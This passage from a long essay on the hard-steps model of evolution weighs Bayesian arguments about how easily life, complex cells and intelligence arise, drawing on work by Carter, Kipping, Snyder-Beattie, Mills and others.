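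He preferred the second explanation, but later climate models supported the first, predicting that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in about 1 Gyr. In response, Carter shortened the window to about 6 Gyr, of which we have used five-sixths, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). He now favoured five hard steps if they all happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here, and considered anything from four to eight plausible. Watson's best guess in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* was four, and he put the number below ten.

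For n hard steps, the relative likelihood of arriving a fraction x of the way through the window is n × xⁿ⁻¹. To show how much the window's length matters, the table compares each number of steps with a single step, first for a window of 10 Gyr and then for one that closes about 1 Gyr from now.

| Hard steps | Likelihood of our date if we are 45% of the way through | Likelihood if we are 80% of the way through |
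|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 1.03 |

We can't tell from the date of our arrival alone whether there was one hard step or ten. With the long window, one step fits nine times as well as six. With the short window, six steps fit about twice as well as one, but that is weak evidence, and twelve steps fit no worse than one. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, used a standard test that penalises adjustable parameters to compare the models, and found that a single hard step did slightly better than a model in which the number could vary.

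Earlier events add some information. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps, n, by setting the average gap, 5.4/(n + 1) Gyr, equal to particular intervals in the Earth's history. Using the 1.1 Gyr they expect the Earth to remain habitable gives 3.9 hard steps. Using the roughly 0.4 Gyr between the Earth becoming habitable and life appearing gives 12.5, or anything from 5.7 to 26 given the uncertainty in that interval. Their middle estimate is at least six. The 3.9 and 12.5 estimates are compatible because individual gaps vary by nearly as much as their average length.

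The fit looks better if we use the whole sequence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveyed published lists of hard steps and picked the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 Gyr, close to the 0.9 Gyr expected for five hard steps in a 5.4 Gyr window.

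This match is less impressive than it looks. Even spacing had become one of the criteria for proposing a hard step, so the lists were bound to be somewhat evenly spaced. The candidates are also spaced more evenly than the model predicts. The shortest gap between them is 0.5 to 0.6 Gyr, but if five points are placed at random on a line of 5.4 Gyr, all four gaps between them will be at least that long only about 5 to 10% of the time. We might expect this if people had picked the candidates partly for their spacing.

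In 1998, Hanson estimated that there were seven to nine hard steps, with a typical gap of 0.3 Gyr, and inferred that about 0.3 Gyr remained before the Earth's window closed. Current estimates of the remaining time are around 1 Gyr. If gaps vary randomly with an average of 0.3 Gyr, only about 4% would last that long. This is evidence against an average gap that short, but it isn't decisive.

### Steps that timing cannot count

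All these estimates cover only steps that evolution could keep attempting. Other steps, which Hanson and colleagues call try-once steps, allow only one attempt. A planet may need the right composition when it forms, or young life may have to stabilise its climate within a limited period or die out. A try-once step with a one-in-a-million chance would make success a million times less likely without changing the average gaps. So a low estimate of n is not evidence that the whole route was easy.

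Any long delay in the Earth's history, such as a wait for oxygen, lowers the estimated number of hard steps. If some process always takes about 2 Gyr, that time is not available for hard steps, and the effective window shrinks from 5.4 to 3.4 Gyr. The 1.1 Gyr still remaining would then suggest about 2.1 hard steps instead of 3.9.

A single event can also count as several steps. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand and stomach all at once, with the range of available designs for each growing steadily over time. The chance of getting the combination then rises as the cube of time, as it would for three separate hard steps. An estimate of n = 6 therefore does not necessarily mean that the fossil record contains six improbable events.

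Catastrophes can hide hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) modelled a planet with six steps, each with an average wait of a thousand planetary lifetimes. Without catastrophes, the steps on successful planets were evenly spaced, as the formula predicts. The paper then added disasters that wiped out early life and undid the first two steps. When these struck about 100 times per planetary lifetime, life on successful planets completed the first three steps in quick succession between disasters, after which it was safe, so the timing looked like that of a history with only four hard steps.

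Catastrophes that mainly threaten complex life would instead bunch the hard steps towards the end. The last 500 million years might then contain several hard steps, whereas the standard model can fit only one or two into that period. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall conclude that earlier work may have underestimated the number of hard steps. Because delays lower the estimate, the usual figure of about four to six is at best a rough guide.

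### Estimating how hard the steps were

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of transitions and used their dates to estimate the average wait for each. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. In one version, they dated these to 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 Gyr ago and the present, in a window that opened 4.2 Gyr ago and lasts 5.2 Gyr.

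For each possible set of average waits, they calculated the probability of the observed gaps and divided it by the probability of completing every transition before the window closed, which corrects for the observation selection effect. As the average waits grow, both probabilities fall towards zero, but their ratio levels off at n!/Tⁿ, where n is the number of transitions and T is the length of the window. The dates are therefore strong evidence against very short waits but don't help distinguish a wait of a thousand Gyr from one of a billion.

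The researchers chose a prior that gives equal probability to every factor of ten in waiting time. Its stated range runs from 10⁻¹⁴ Gyr, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ Gyr. They defend the long waits by arguing that a transition may need a specific combination of many parts, and that each additional yes-or-no requirement halves its chance. The table gives the probability, before and after they used the dates, that a planet like ours has a better than 1% chance of completing the sequence.

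| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

These are large changes, and they come mostly from ruling out fast transitions. The more extreme results need caution. In the version with two transitions, about a third of the final probability falls on chances of success below 10⁻²⁴. But two transitions at the stated maximum of 10¹⁰ Gyr each would still have about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success, so the published figures must come from a wider range than the paper describes. With either range, how far the chance lies below 1% depends largely on the prior's upper limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary.

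They also calculated how low the upper limit on average waits would have to be to weaken their conclusion. With three transitions, the prior would have to rule out average waits above 40 Gyr for all of them, and even then there would be only a 10% probability that the chance of success exceeded 10%. They consider such a limit unrealistic. It seems hard to defend, given how little anyone knows about the chemistry of life's origin, but a prior that treats a wait of 10¹⁰ Gyr as no less likely than one of 10 Gyr is also a substantial assumption.

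New evidence could overturn the result more convincingly. A second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would rule out extremely long waits for that transition. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so the analysis excludes it. Earlier fossils would help less, because even complex cells from 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an average wait of over a trillion years for such cells to evolve. Evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for far longer than climate models predict would also undermine the case for hard steps.

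The self-indication assumption (SIA) would overturn the result without new evidence. It weights each set of waiting times by its chance of success, which exactly cancels the division by that chance used to correct for the selection effect. Very long waiting times then become very improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show this, but set SIA aside because of its other consequences.

### If most habitable planets are short-lived

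Simpson proposes an explanation of our late arrival that needs no hard steps. Carter reasoned as if every suitable planet stayed habitable for about as long as Earth, but many may stay habitable for much less time. Mars, for instance, seems to have kept its surface water for only a small fraction of the Sun's lifetime.

Suppose that intelligence always takes exactly 4 Gyr to evolve. Observers will then arise only on planets whose habitable windows are longer than that. If very long windows are rare, most of these planets will have windows only a little longer than 4 Gyr, and their observers will arrive near the end. For example, if each doubling of the minimum length makes windows four times rarer, 36% of observers will arrive at least 80% of the way through their planet's window, as we did, even though evolution needed no luck.

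Observers would still arise on only a small fraction of all the planets that were ever habitable. The fraction would be much larger among planets that are habitable now, because long-lived planets make up a larger share of those. Suppose 1,000 planets are each habitable for 10 million years and one is habitable for 5 Gyr. Only one planet in 1,001 lasts long enough for intelligence, but it accounts for a third of the total habitable time. If the planets become habitable at random times, about a third of those habitable at any moment will be long-lived.

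Simpson still has to explain why intelligence should reliably take about 4 Gyr to evolve. He suggests that evolution needed that long to produce bodies large enough for intelligence. Body mass grew by more than 16 orders of magnitude from the first microbes to us, and the mass of the largest organisms on Earth roughly fits a curve that doubles every 55 million years. If this growth is a regular process, like the slow spread of a random walk, it should take billions of years elsewhere too.

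However, whales grew a thousandfold in about 50 million years, and at that rate evolution could have covered the whole range in a little over 250 million. Carter had calculated that steady selection toward humans could have produced us tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did. So natural selection itself doesn't seem to require 4 Gyr. Short windows are plausible, and they weaken the inference from our late arrival to hard steps, but the claim that intelligence evolves slowly and reliably is based on fossils from only one planet.

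### Whether biology and the Sun are unrelated

Carter's argument assumes that the time intelligence takes to evolve on a planet is independent of the lifetime of the planet's star. The astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested in 1999 that the two might be linked. Complex life on land needs an ozone layer to block ultraviolet light, and the time a planet takes to form one may be correlated with the evolution of its star. If so, intelligence could typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts, and the similarity between the two times would not be a coincidence.

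Mills and colleagues argue that the Earth was at first unfit for humans and for some of our ancestors, and that each could evolve only after the global environment had changed. On this view, we arrived late because the conditions we needed took a long time to develop, and there may have been no hard steps. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

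This gives a reason why intelligence might be delayed on a planet where it evolves easily, which Carter could not think of. It does not fully remove the coincidence. If geology set the pace independently of the Sun, we can still ask why conditions became suitable about 1 Gyr before the Earth becomes too hot, and not long after it. Hanson similarly argues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that, without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap between major transitions to be about as long as the time remaining. His objection has some force, but it is weaker because researchers took spacing into account when choosing the transitions.

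Another proposal is that catastrophes across the galaxy, such as gamma-ray bursts, held back intelligence until they became rare enough. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this in a model with five easy steps that, without catastrophes, would have produced intelligence 97% of the time. Any steps that the catastrophes could not undo happened early in the model. On Earth, however, complex cells took well over a billion years to appear, even though they evolved in the oceans, where gamma-ray bursts would do much less damage than on land. Bursts might therefore explain why land animals appeared late, but not why complex cells took so long.

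Some hard steps might remain even if the environment did delay complex life. Carter considered the possibility that the window for complex life opened less than 1 Gyr ago, when there was enough oxygen, and will close in about another 1 Gyr. We would then be near the middle of a much shorter window, which brings the estimate back to his original one or two hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a similar test in which land vertebrates and then intelligence became possible only after oxygen rose. Shorter waits became more likely, but over 60% of the probability remained on chances of success below one in 10¹². Like their other extreme results, that figure depends on the longest wait the prior allows.

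## Does life's early start show that the first step was easy?

Life seems to have started soon after the Earth could support it. Zircon crystals show that the planet had liquid water 4.4 Gyr ago, and the oldest undisputed microfossils are nearly 3.5 Gyr old. Less certain signs of life date from 3.7 and 4.1 Gyr ago. Likely events tend to happen sooner than unlikely ones, so this early start looks like evidence that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is an easy step.

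However, we might also see an early start if life's origin was very unlikely and later steps were slow. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gives an example. Suppose evolution always takes 3.7 Gyr to get from the first life to a species that can date rocks. The Earth should stay suitable for such a species for about another 0.9 Gyr, so life had to start at least 2.8 Gyr ago for one to evolve here. That left a period of 1.6 Gyr in which life could start. If life's origin was extremely unlikely, then on the few planets with observers it would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. It would fall in the first 0.7 Gyr about 44% of the time, so an early start would be unremarkable.

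### A lottery with unknown odds

Lineweaver and Davis (2002) were the first to model the argument formally, in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common…?* They compared life's origin to a daily lottery with unknown odds. A gambler who wins within three days can infer that the odds are probably not one in a million.

They estimated that life took at most 600 million years to appear once giant impacts had stopped sterilising the Earth. Let q be the chance that life starts on a planet like ours within 600 million years. To allow for the selection effect, they considered only planets where life starts within twice that time, and asked how often it starts in the first half:

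q / [1 − (1 − q)²] = 1 / (2 − q)

They treated all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, and concluded with 95% confidence that life starts on more than 13% of such planets within roughly the first billion years.

Very little of this conclusion comes from the data. The formula gives 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1 when q is 1, so the early start can favour the easiest origin over the hardest by only 2 to 1. Their prior alone implied with 95% confidence that the figure was above about 10%. The result also depends on how late life could have started. In a follow-up, *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, the limit rises to 36% if life took less than 200 million years but could have taken a billion.

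Flambaum (2003), in a *Comment* on the 2002 paper, objected that life had to start early whatever its odds, because about ten crucial steps had to follow it. Lineweaver and Davis, in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003), replied that life only had to start long before us, not soon after the Earth formed. If life had started a billion years later, we would have found ourselves on an older Earth. This reply is fair as long as the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, which is about what current climate models allow.

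They also pointed out that life took about 0.1 Gyr to start, while perhaps 2 Gyr remained before the Earth became uninhabitable. If life's origin had been a hard step, the two periods should have been similar, since successful hard steps tend to be evenly spaced. But in about 5% of cases, a hard first step would take no more than a twentieth of the time remaining, however many hard steps there were. With more recent figures of 0.2 Gyr for life to start and 0.9 Gyr remaining, the chance of a hard first step happening so early is about 18%, so life's early start is weak evidence against a hard first step.

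### How much the prior contributed

A uniform prior on q is less neutral than it looks. It gives a chance between 49% and 51% the same probability as one between 0 and 2%, so it almost ignores chances like one in a million. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer 2008) instead uses the average wait for life and gives equal probability to every factor of ten. With life starting after 0.25 Gyr, the best-fitting average wait is also about 0.25 Gyr. That wait fits only about six times as well as an enormously long one, and once the wait exceeds a few billion years, making it longer hardly changes the fit. So the early start is some evidence that life starts easily, but it can't rule out that life has started only once in the universe.

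Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that included the time evolution needs afterwards. For life to have a very high rate rather than a very low one, the evidence is roughly:

time in which life could have started early enough for us / time in which it did start

In their optimistic case, life started within 200 million years and could have taken 3 billion, so the evidence favors an easy first step by 15 to 1. In a conservative case, life took up to 800 million years out of a possible 900 million, and the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. They got 300 to 1 only by supposing that life started within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

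They then tried three priors on the optimistic case. A uniform prior on the rate made rapid life nearly certain, and a uniform prior on the average wait made it very unlikely. The data barely mattered in either case. The third prior gave equal probability to every factor of ten, from one origin per thousand Gyr to a thousand per Gyr. This left about a 12% chance that the rate was below one per Gyr. If the range extends down to 10⁻²² per Gyr, or roughly one origin in the observable universe, that chance rises to about 40%.

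A good theory of how life began could supply a better prior, but nobody has one yet. In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) estimates that a simple cell contains up to about a billion bits of information. Assembling it in 500 million years would mean gaining about two bits a year. A pool of suitable chemicals might supply 100 bits a second if it lost none, but it might lose almost all of them, and Endres considers the barriers formidable.

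Finding a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily than its early start on Earth is because, as Spiegel and Turner note, our existence doesn't require life to have arisen anywhere else in the galaxy.

### Life and intelligence together

Spiegel and Turner had to choose how long evolution takes after life begins. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, instead treated this time as unknown. He assumed that life and intelligence each arise at a constant rate, and required both to appear within a habitable window of T = 5.3 Gyr. He then compared a fast origin of life with a slow one, assuming that intelligence is slow in both cases.

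If only intelligence is slow, it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the window, so the probability per unit of time that it arrives now is 1/T. If both are slow, the probability per unit of time that the second step happens at our date, t, is 2t/T². The probability that the first step had already happened by the date of the earliest evidence for life, t_L, is then t_L/t. Multiplying these gives 2t_L/T², so the odds in favour of a fast origin of life are:

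(1/T) / (2t_L/T²) = T / (2t_L)

The undisputed microfossils give odds of about 2.8 to 1, and the 4.1-Gyr-old carbon gives 8.7 to 1. Kipping describes these as minimum odds because they rise if intelligence evolves faster. They need no prior over the rates because they compare two extremes. He also averaged over the possible rates for intelligence, using a prior that favours chances near 0 and near 1 equally, and got odds of 3.1 to 1 and 9.5 to 1.

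For intelligence, by contrast, a very fast rate was incompatible with our late arrival, and a very slow one fitted the dates about one and a half times as well as the average over all rates. Kipping describes this as 3:2 odds that intelligence would rarely evolve again if we reran Earth's history.

His 2025 paper uses a new date for the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all known life descends. A genetic study dated LUCA to about 4.2 Gyr ago, only 0.2 Gyr after the first good evidence of oceans. With this date, the odds rise to 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong" evidence. They stay above 10 to 1 however long the biosphere lasts, and even if an unknown civilisation arose 350 million years ago. The uncertainty in LUCA's date alone means the odds could be anywhere from about 10 to 1 to 18 to 1.

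Kipping cautions that the date may be wrong. It is surprisingly early for an organism as complex as LUCA seems to have been. Endres describes LUCA as already having much of the machinery of modern microbes, including defences against viruses, and living among other organisms. If the date is right, either evolution produced LUCA within about 200 million years or it began earlier somewhere else. Kipping calculates that the odds would still be at least 9 to 1 if life began on Mars and travelled here. *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* adds that a Martian origin becomes relatively more likely as the number of difficult steps in life's origin increases.

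A bigger problem is that Kipping's model treats everything between the first life and us as one step. If k slow steps had to follow life in order, the same reasoning gives odds of:

kT / {(k + 1) × t × [1 − (1 − t_L/t)ᵏ]}

With one later step, this reduces to Kipping's formula. The table uses his window of 5.3 Gyr and shows the odds in favour of a fast origin of life when there are more later steps.

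| Earliest evidence of life | One slow step after life | Four | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland fossils, 3.7 Gyr ago | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Carbon in zircon, 4.1 Gyr ago | 8.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| LUCA, 4.2 Gyr ago | 13.0 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

Flambaum's objection therefore still has some force. When many hard steps have to fit into the window, the first usually comes early. Kipping's odds are a minimum only if a single slow step followed the origin of life. If four did, even the LUCA date falls well short of strong evidence that the first step was easy.

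### Three parts of the same evidence

Brewer's 2008 formula and Kipping's look like rivals, but Brewer and colleagues use full indexical conditioning to show that the two draw on different parts of the same evidence. Suppose there are N habitable planets, life starts on each at a rate λ, and the window lasts for a time T. If life started here after a time a, and the present time is t, the likelihood is proportional to:

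(1 − e^(−NλT)) × [(1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λT))] × [λe^(−λa) / (1 − e^(−λt))]

The first factor is the probability that life starts anywhere. The second is the probability that life has started on a planet by now, given that it starts there at some point in the window. The third covers how early it started, given that it has started by now. Brewer used only the third factor in 2008, while a simplified version of Kipping's model uses the second and third.

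The table works this through for a million planets, with a = 0.5 Gyr, t = 4.5 Gyr and T = 10 Gyr.

| Rate per Gyr | Life starts somewhere | Started by now | Started this early | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.001 |

The early start alone favours the fast rate over one in a million by 3.3 to 1. Including our date multiplies this by 2.2, giving 7.4 to 1. Our existence doesn't affect that comparison, because life would almost certainly start somewhere at either rate. It is strong evidence against a rate of one in a billion, but only because the example has just a million planets. With a trillion planets, one in a billion would fit the evidence as well as one in a million.

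This calculation assumes that a planet has the same number of observers, on average, no matter when life began there. If later steps are slow, planets where life starts early will produce more observers, which weakens the evidence again. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic.

### The problem of old evidence

All of these papers accept Carter's view that the mere existence of life on Earth is little or no evidence about how easily life starts. The physicist Daniel Whitmire argued against this view in *Abiogenesis the Carter argument reconsidered* (2023). He developed the argument in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), where he claims that Carter's reasoning runs into the problem of old evidence, a known puzzle about Bayes' rule.

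Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and you want to know whether it is fair or has two heads. Before the tosses, the probability of three heads was 1/8 if the coin was fair and 1 if it had two heads, so the result favours the two-headed coin by 8 to 1. It would clearly be wrong to give the result a probability of 1 on both hypotheses because you already know it, and conclude that it favours neither. Scientists similarly count the long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity.

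Whitmire thinks that Carter made the same mistake by giving life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not. Before life began, Earth was a lifeless planet like any other. If life typically starts much sooner than a planet becomes uninhabitable, it was almost certain to start here. If it typically takes much longer, Whitmire puts the chance below 1 in 10. The existence of life on Earth would then favour an easy origin by more than 10 to 1, and someone who began undecided should be at least 91% confident in it. He agrees that the early date does not by itself show that life starts easily.

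The coin differs from the Earth because you would have been there to see tails, whereas nobody would have been here to find the Earth lifeless. Suppose a newspaper interviews a lottery winner. Readers can't infer from the interview that the lottery was easy to win. She was much more likely to win an easy lottery than a hard one, but the newspaper chose her because she had won, and if enough people played, it would have found a winner in either. We picked out the Earth in much the same way, because we live here.

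So we can follow Whitmire's advice to evaluate the evidence as if life had not yet begun, and still reach Carter's conclusion. The first factor in Brewer and colleagues' formula is the probability, judged before life has begun, that it will start somewhere. With enough planets, this probability is close to 1 whether life's origin is easy or hard.

In an example from Whitmire that seems closer to the case of life on Earth, your existence is good evidence that your parents did not use contraception. This inference works because the same world contains couples who used contraception and couples who did not, and most people come from couples who did not. But "life starts easily" and "life rarely starts" describe two different worlds, and in each of them every observer comes from a planet where life started. To favour the first world because it has more such planets, you need something like SIA,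 which Whitmire mentions as possible further support.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, extend Whitmire's argument to technological civilisations. Let n be the expected number of civilisations now sending out detectable signals in the observable universe, including ours. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is below 5% when n is less than 0.051, so they reject those values with 95% confidence. They then took published ranges for each factor in the Drake equation and discarded every combination below the limit. This raised the share of combinations with n above 1 from 74% to 97.6%. They also calculate that the chance of another such civilisation in the observable universe is 42% if n is exactly 1, but only 2.5% at their lower limit.

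If the observable universe were all there is, we would hardly need Whitmire's argument to set this limit, because the existence factor would count against low values of n in the same way. But if n is 0.001 and the whole universe is a million times larger than the observable part, it should contain about 1,000 civilisations, almost all of which would see no others. Our existence would then be unsurprising, even though n is far below the limit. Baak and Snoek accept that their starting premise is open to dispute.

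### What an easy start would leave unexplained

Even if life starts easily, we still have to explain why we arrived so late. Lineweaver and Davis noted that their result was compatible with Carter's, because life could be common and intelligence rare. On the hard-steps model, the time the Earth has left suggests about four hard steps, whichever steps those were. If life's origin was not one of them, they all came after it. The higher estimate of 12.5 hard steps would then no longer apply, because it treated the wait for life as a typical gap between hard steps.

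The case for an easy start is strongest if few hard steps followed it. If there were nine, life's early start gives odds of only about 3 to 1, rather than Kipping's 13 to 1. I think the evidence moderately favours an easy origin of life, but it is almost no help in judging how hard it is to reach intelligence. If life starts on most suitable planets and technological species are still very rare, then life on nearly all of those planets must fail to get from the first cells to a species like ours.

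## Must a step that happened only once have been hard?

Besides the dates, the number of times each step happened on Earth gives biologists a clue to which steps were hard. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times in separate lineages, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". Complex cells, which have a nucleus and internal compartments, seem to have evolved only once, so it is natural to infer that they were much harder to evolve.

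In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler turned this inference into a test. To count as hard, a step had to be essential for an intelligent species and to have happened only once in the history of life. They realised that a trait might look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. To guard against this, they considered only traits that depend on many genes, because they thought a lineage was unlikely to lose such a trait without leaving traces in its descendants. They proposed ten steps that met these criteria.

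All eight published lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed include the origin of life and the origin of humans. Six include complex cells, five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four include animals. Four of these five steps happened in our ancestors. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved in the ancestors of cyanobacteria instead, but we could not breathe without it.

Our existence required complex cells to originate once but not twice, so the observation selection effect does not distort the evidence from the lack of a second origin. If the step has a constant chance per unit of time, with an average wait of w, the chance that it does not happen again during a later period s is e^(−s/w). Here s is about 1.65 Gyr, the age of the oldest fossils that look like complex cells.

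| Average wait for complex cells | Chance of no second origin in 1.65 Gyr |
|---|---|
| 0.1 Gyr | About 1 in 15 million |
| 0.5 Gyr | 4% |
| 5 Gyr | 72% |
| 50 Gyr | 97% |
| 5,000 Gyr | 99.97% |

A single origin is therefore strong evidence against a very short expected wait, but it barely distinguishes an expected wait of 50 Gyr from one of 5,000 Gyr. Even this holds only if we would know about a second origin and the first did nothing to prevent one. Mills and colleagues question both assumptions.

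### Lineages that left no trace

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that biologists usually consider unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language, and 55 that evolved more than once. According to Live Science, he found that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, with human language an exception, while many of the repeated ones came much later. Vermeij argues that the older an innovation is, the more time other lineages that evolved it have had to disappear. But the oldest innovations were also some of the most fundamental, so they may have been harder to evolve.

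Vermeij also looked at the size of groups that had independently evolved a fairly recent innovation, such as a tooth on the shell that some sea snails use to attack prey. Between half and three-quarters of the groups with a fossil record had five or fewer species, and a group that small can easily die out. If two closely related lineages evolved the same thing long ago, their genes may also have changed too much since then for anyone to tell that it evolved twice.

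The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a step that happened more than once could seem to have happened only once. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a cyanobacterium that became the ancestor of the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. That cell's descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long considered the event unique, until they recognised that *Paulinella* had acquired similar compartments from a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species with these newer compartments are known. Mills and colleagues argue that if those species had lived and died out before animals evolved, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as evidence of a separate origin.

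Complex cells may also have evolved more than once. Many fossils from between 2.5 and 0.54 billion years ago look like complex cells but are hard to classify, and some may come from separate mergers of simpler cells that left no living descendants. Life may have started more than once too. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated in 1983 that it could have had at least ten separate origins, with all but one dying out.

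How much this matters depends on how often lineages disappear. Suppose complex cells arose ten times. If each of the nine lineages other than ours had a 5% chance of leaving living descendants, there would be a 63% chance that all nine had disappeared. If each had a 50% chance, that would fall to 0.2%. Nobody knows the real figure. *Paulinella* is a good reason not to trust apparent uniqueness, but its ancestor was already a complex cell, so we can infer little from it about how easily complex cells evolve. The possibility of lost lineages weakens the case for a hard step, but it isn't evidence that the step happened more than once.

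### Lineages that block later ones

The first origin can also prevent a second. Charles Darwin suggested in a letter that one reason life does not keep starting afresh is that any promising matter that formed today would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Ecologists call it a priority effect when the order in which species arrive determines which can establish themselves.

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) worked out in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* how this could happen for phototrophy, the ability to use light for energy. It has evolved twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a pigment called retinal, and apparently never again in about 3.5 billion years. The chlorophyll system is a large protein complex that typically pumps two to four protons across a membrane for each particle of light it absorbs, while the retinal system is a single small protein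 that pumps one.

In their model, chlorophyll does better in dim light because it gets more energy from the available light, while retinal does better in bright light because it delivers more energy for each unit of protein the cell has to build. The advantage switches at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, close to the brightness above which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean, so the model seems at least partly right. A newly evolved system would start out less efficient than whichever of these was already established, and would soon lose to it.

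The model explains why a new system would fail, but there is no evidence that any have appeared. Phototrophy in general is also not one of the five candidates. The version that releases oxygen evolved only once, within the chlorophyll lineage, and needs two light-harvesting systems working together and a catalyst that can split water. The Earth scientists Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson have speculated that the first cyanobacteria outcompeted any rivals before those rivals could perfect the chemistry.

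The first lineage to take a step can also destroy the conditions that another would need to take it. The astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began without oxygen and later filled the air with it. Even if life could start easily on the early Earth, that oxygen might now prevent it from starting again.

If the first origin blocks all later ones, every figure in the right-hand column of the table becomes 100%, and a single origin is no evidence that the step was hard. But blocking is more plausible for some steps than others. The biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle suggested that complex cells once had several near-equivalents, but they called the idea that our lineage outcompeted the others "ecologically naive".

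Whether the origin of animals happened only once depends on how you describe it. At least four other lineages, including plants and fungi, evolved complex bodies with many cells. Animals are unique if you specify cells that can swallow other cells, which the cell walls of plants and fungi prevent. Mills and colleagues suggest that animals may have filled the niche for bodies of this kind. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* instead describes some innovations as "Black Swan events", which happened only once because so many factors had to come together. Almost any event is unique if you describe it in enough detail, so counting how often a step happened is useful only when the description covers what a technological species needs. Nobody knows whether such a species needs cells that swallow other cells.

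### First and therefore alone

Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, or among primates more generally, before our species took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, Earth once had at least two species with human-like intelligence, and only one remains because it displaced the other.

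However, Neanderthals were so closely related to us that much of their intelligence must have come from ancestors we shared. At most, they are evidence that the last few changes were easy, not that the whole route from the first animals was easy.

The lack of a second intelligent species is also little evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because we appeared so recently. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and electronics are about a century old. Even if Earth produced a new human-like species every 10 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing within 300,000 years of the first would be only 3%. The first technological species on a planet will therefore nearly always be the only one so far, however easily intelligence evolves. The long wait before we appeared may still be evidence that the step was hard.

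### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues attribute that wait largely to the environment. Each step had an environmental window, a period when conditions on Earth allowed it, and these windows opened at different times. Oxygen is their main example. The air had almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

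| Step | Oxygen needed, compared with today | When the air reliably had enough | Share of Earth's history already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 Gyr ago | Up to 52% |
| Animals | Disputed, perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not before the Great Oxidation | About half or more |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 0.4 Gyr ago | Up to 91% |
| Industry based on burning fuel | About 88% | About 0.4 Gyr ago | Up to 91% |

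The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently, and the figure for industry is the oxygen level a fire needs to catch and keep burning in the open air. The figure for animals is the least certain. In one experiment with yeast that forms clusters of cells, the clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Low oxygen might therefore have held early animals back. But the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails, which yeast lack, and a colony could have beaten its tails in unison to bring in more oxygen.

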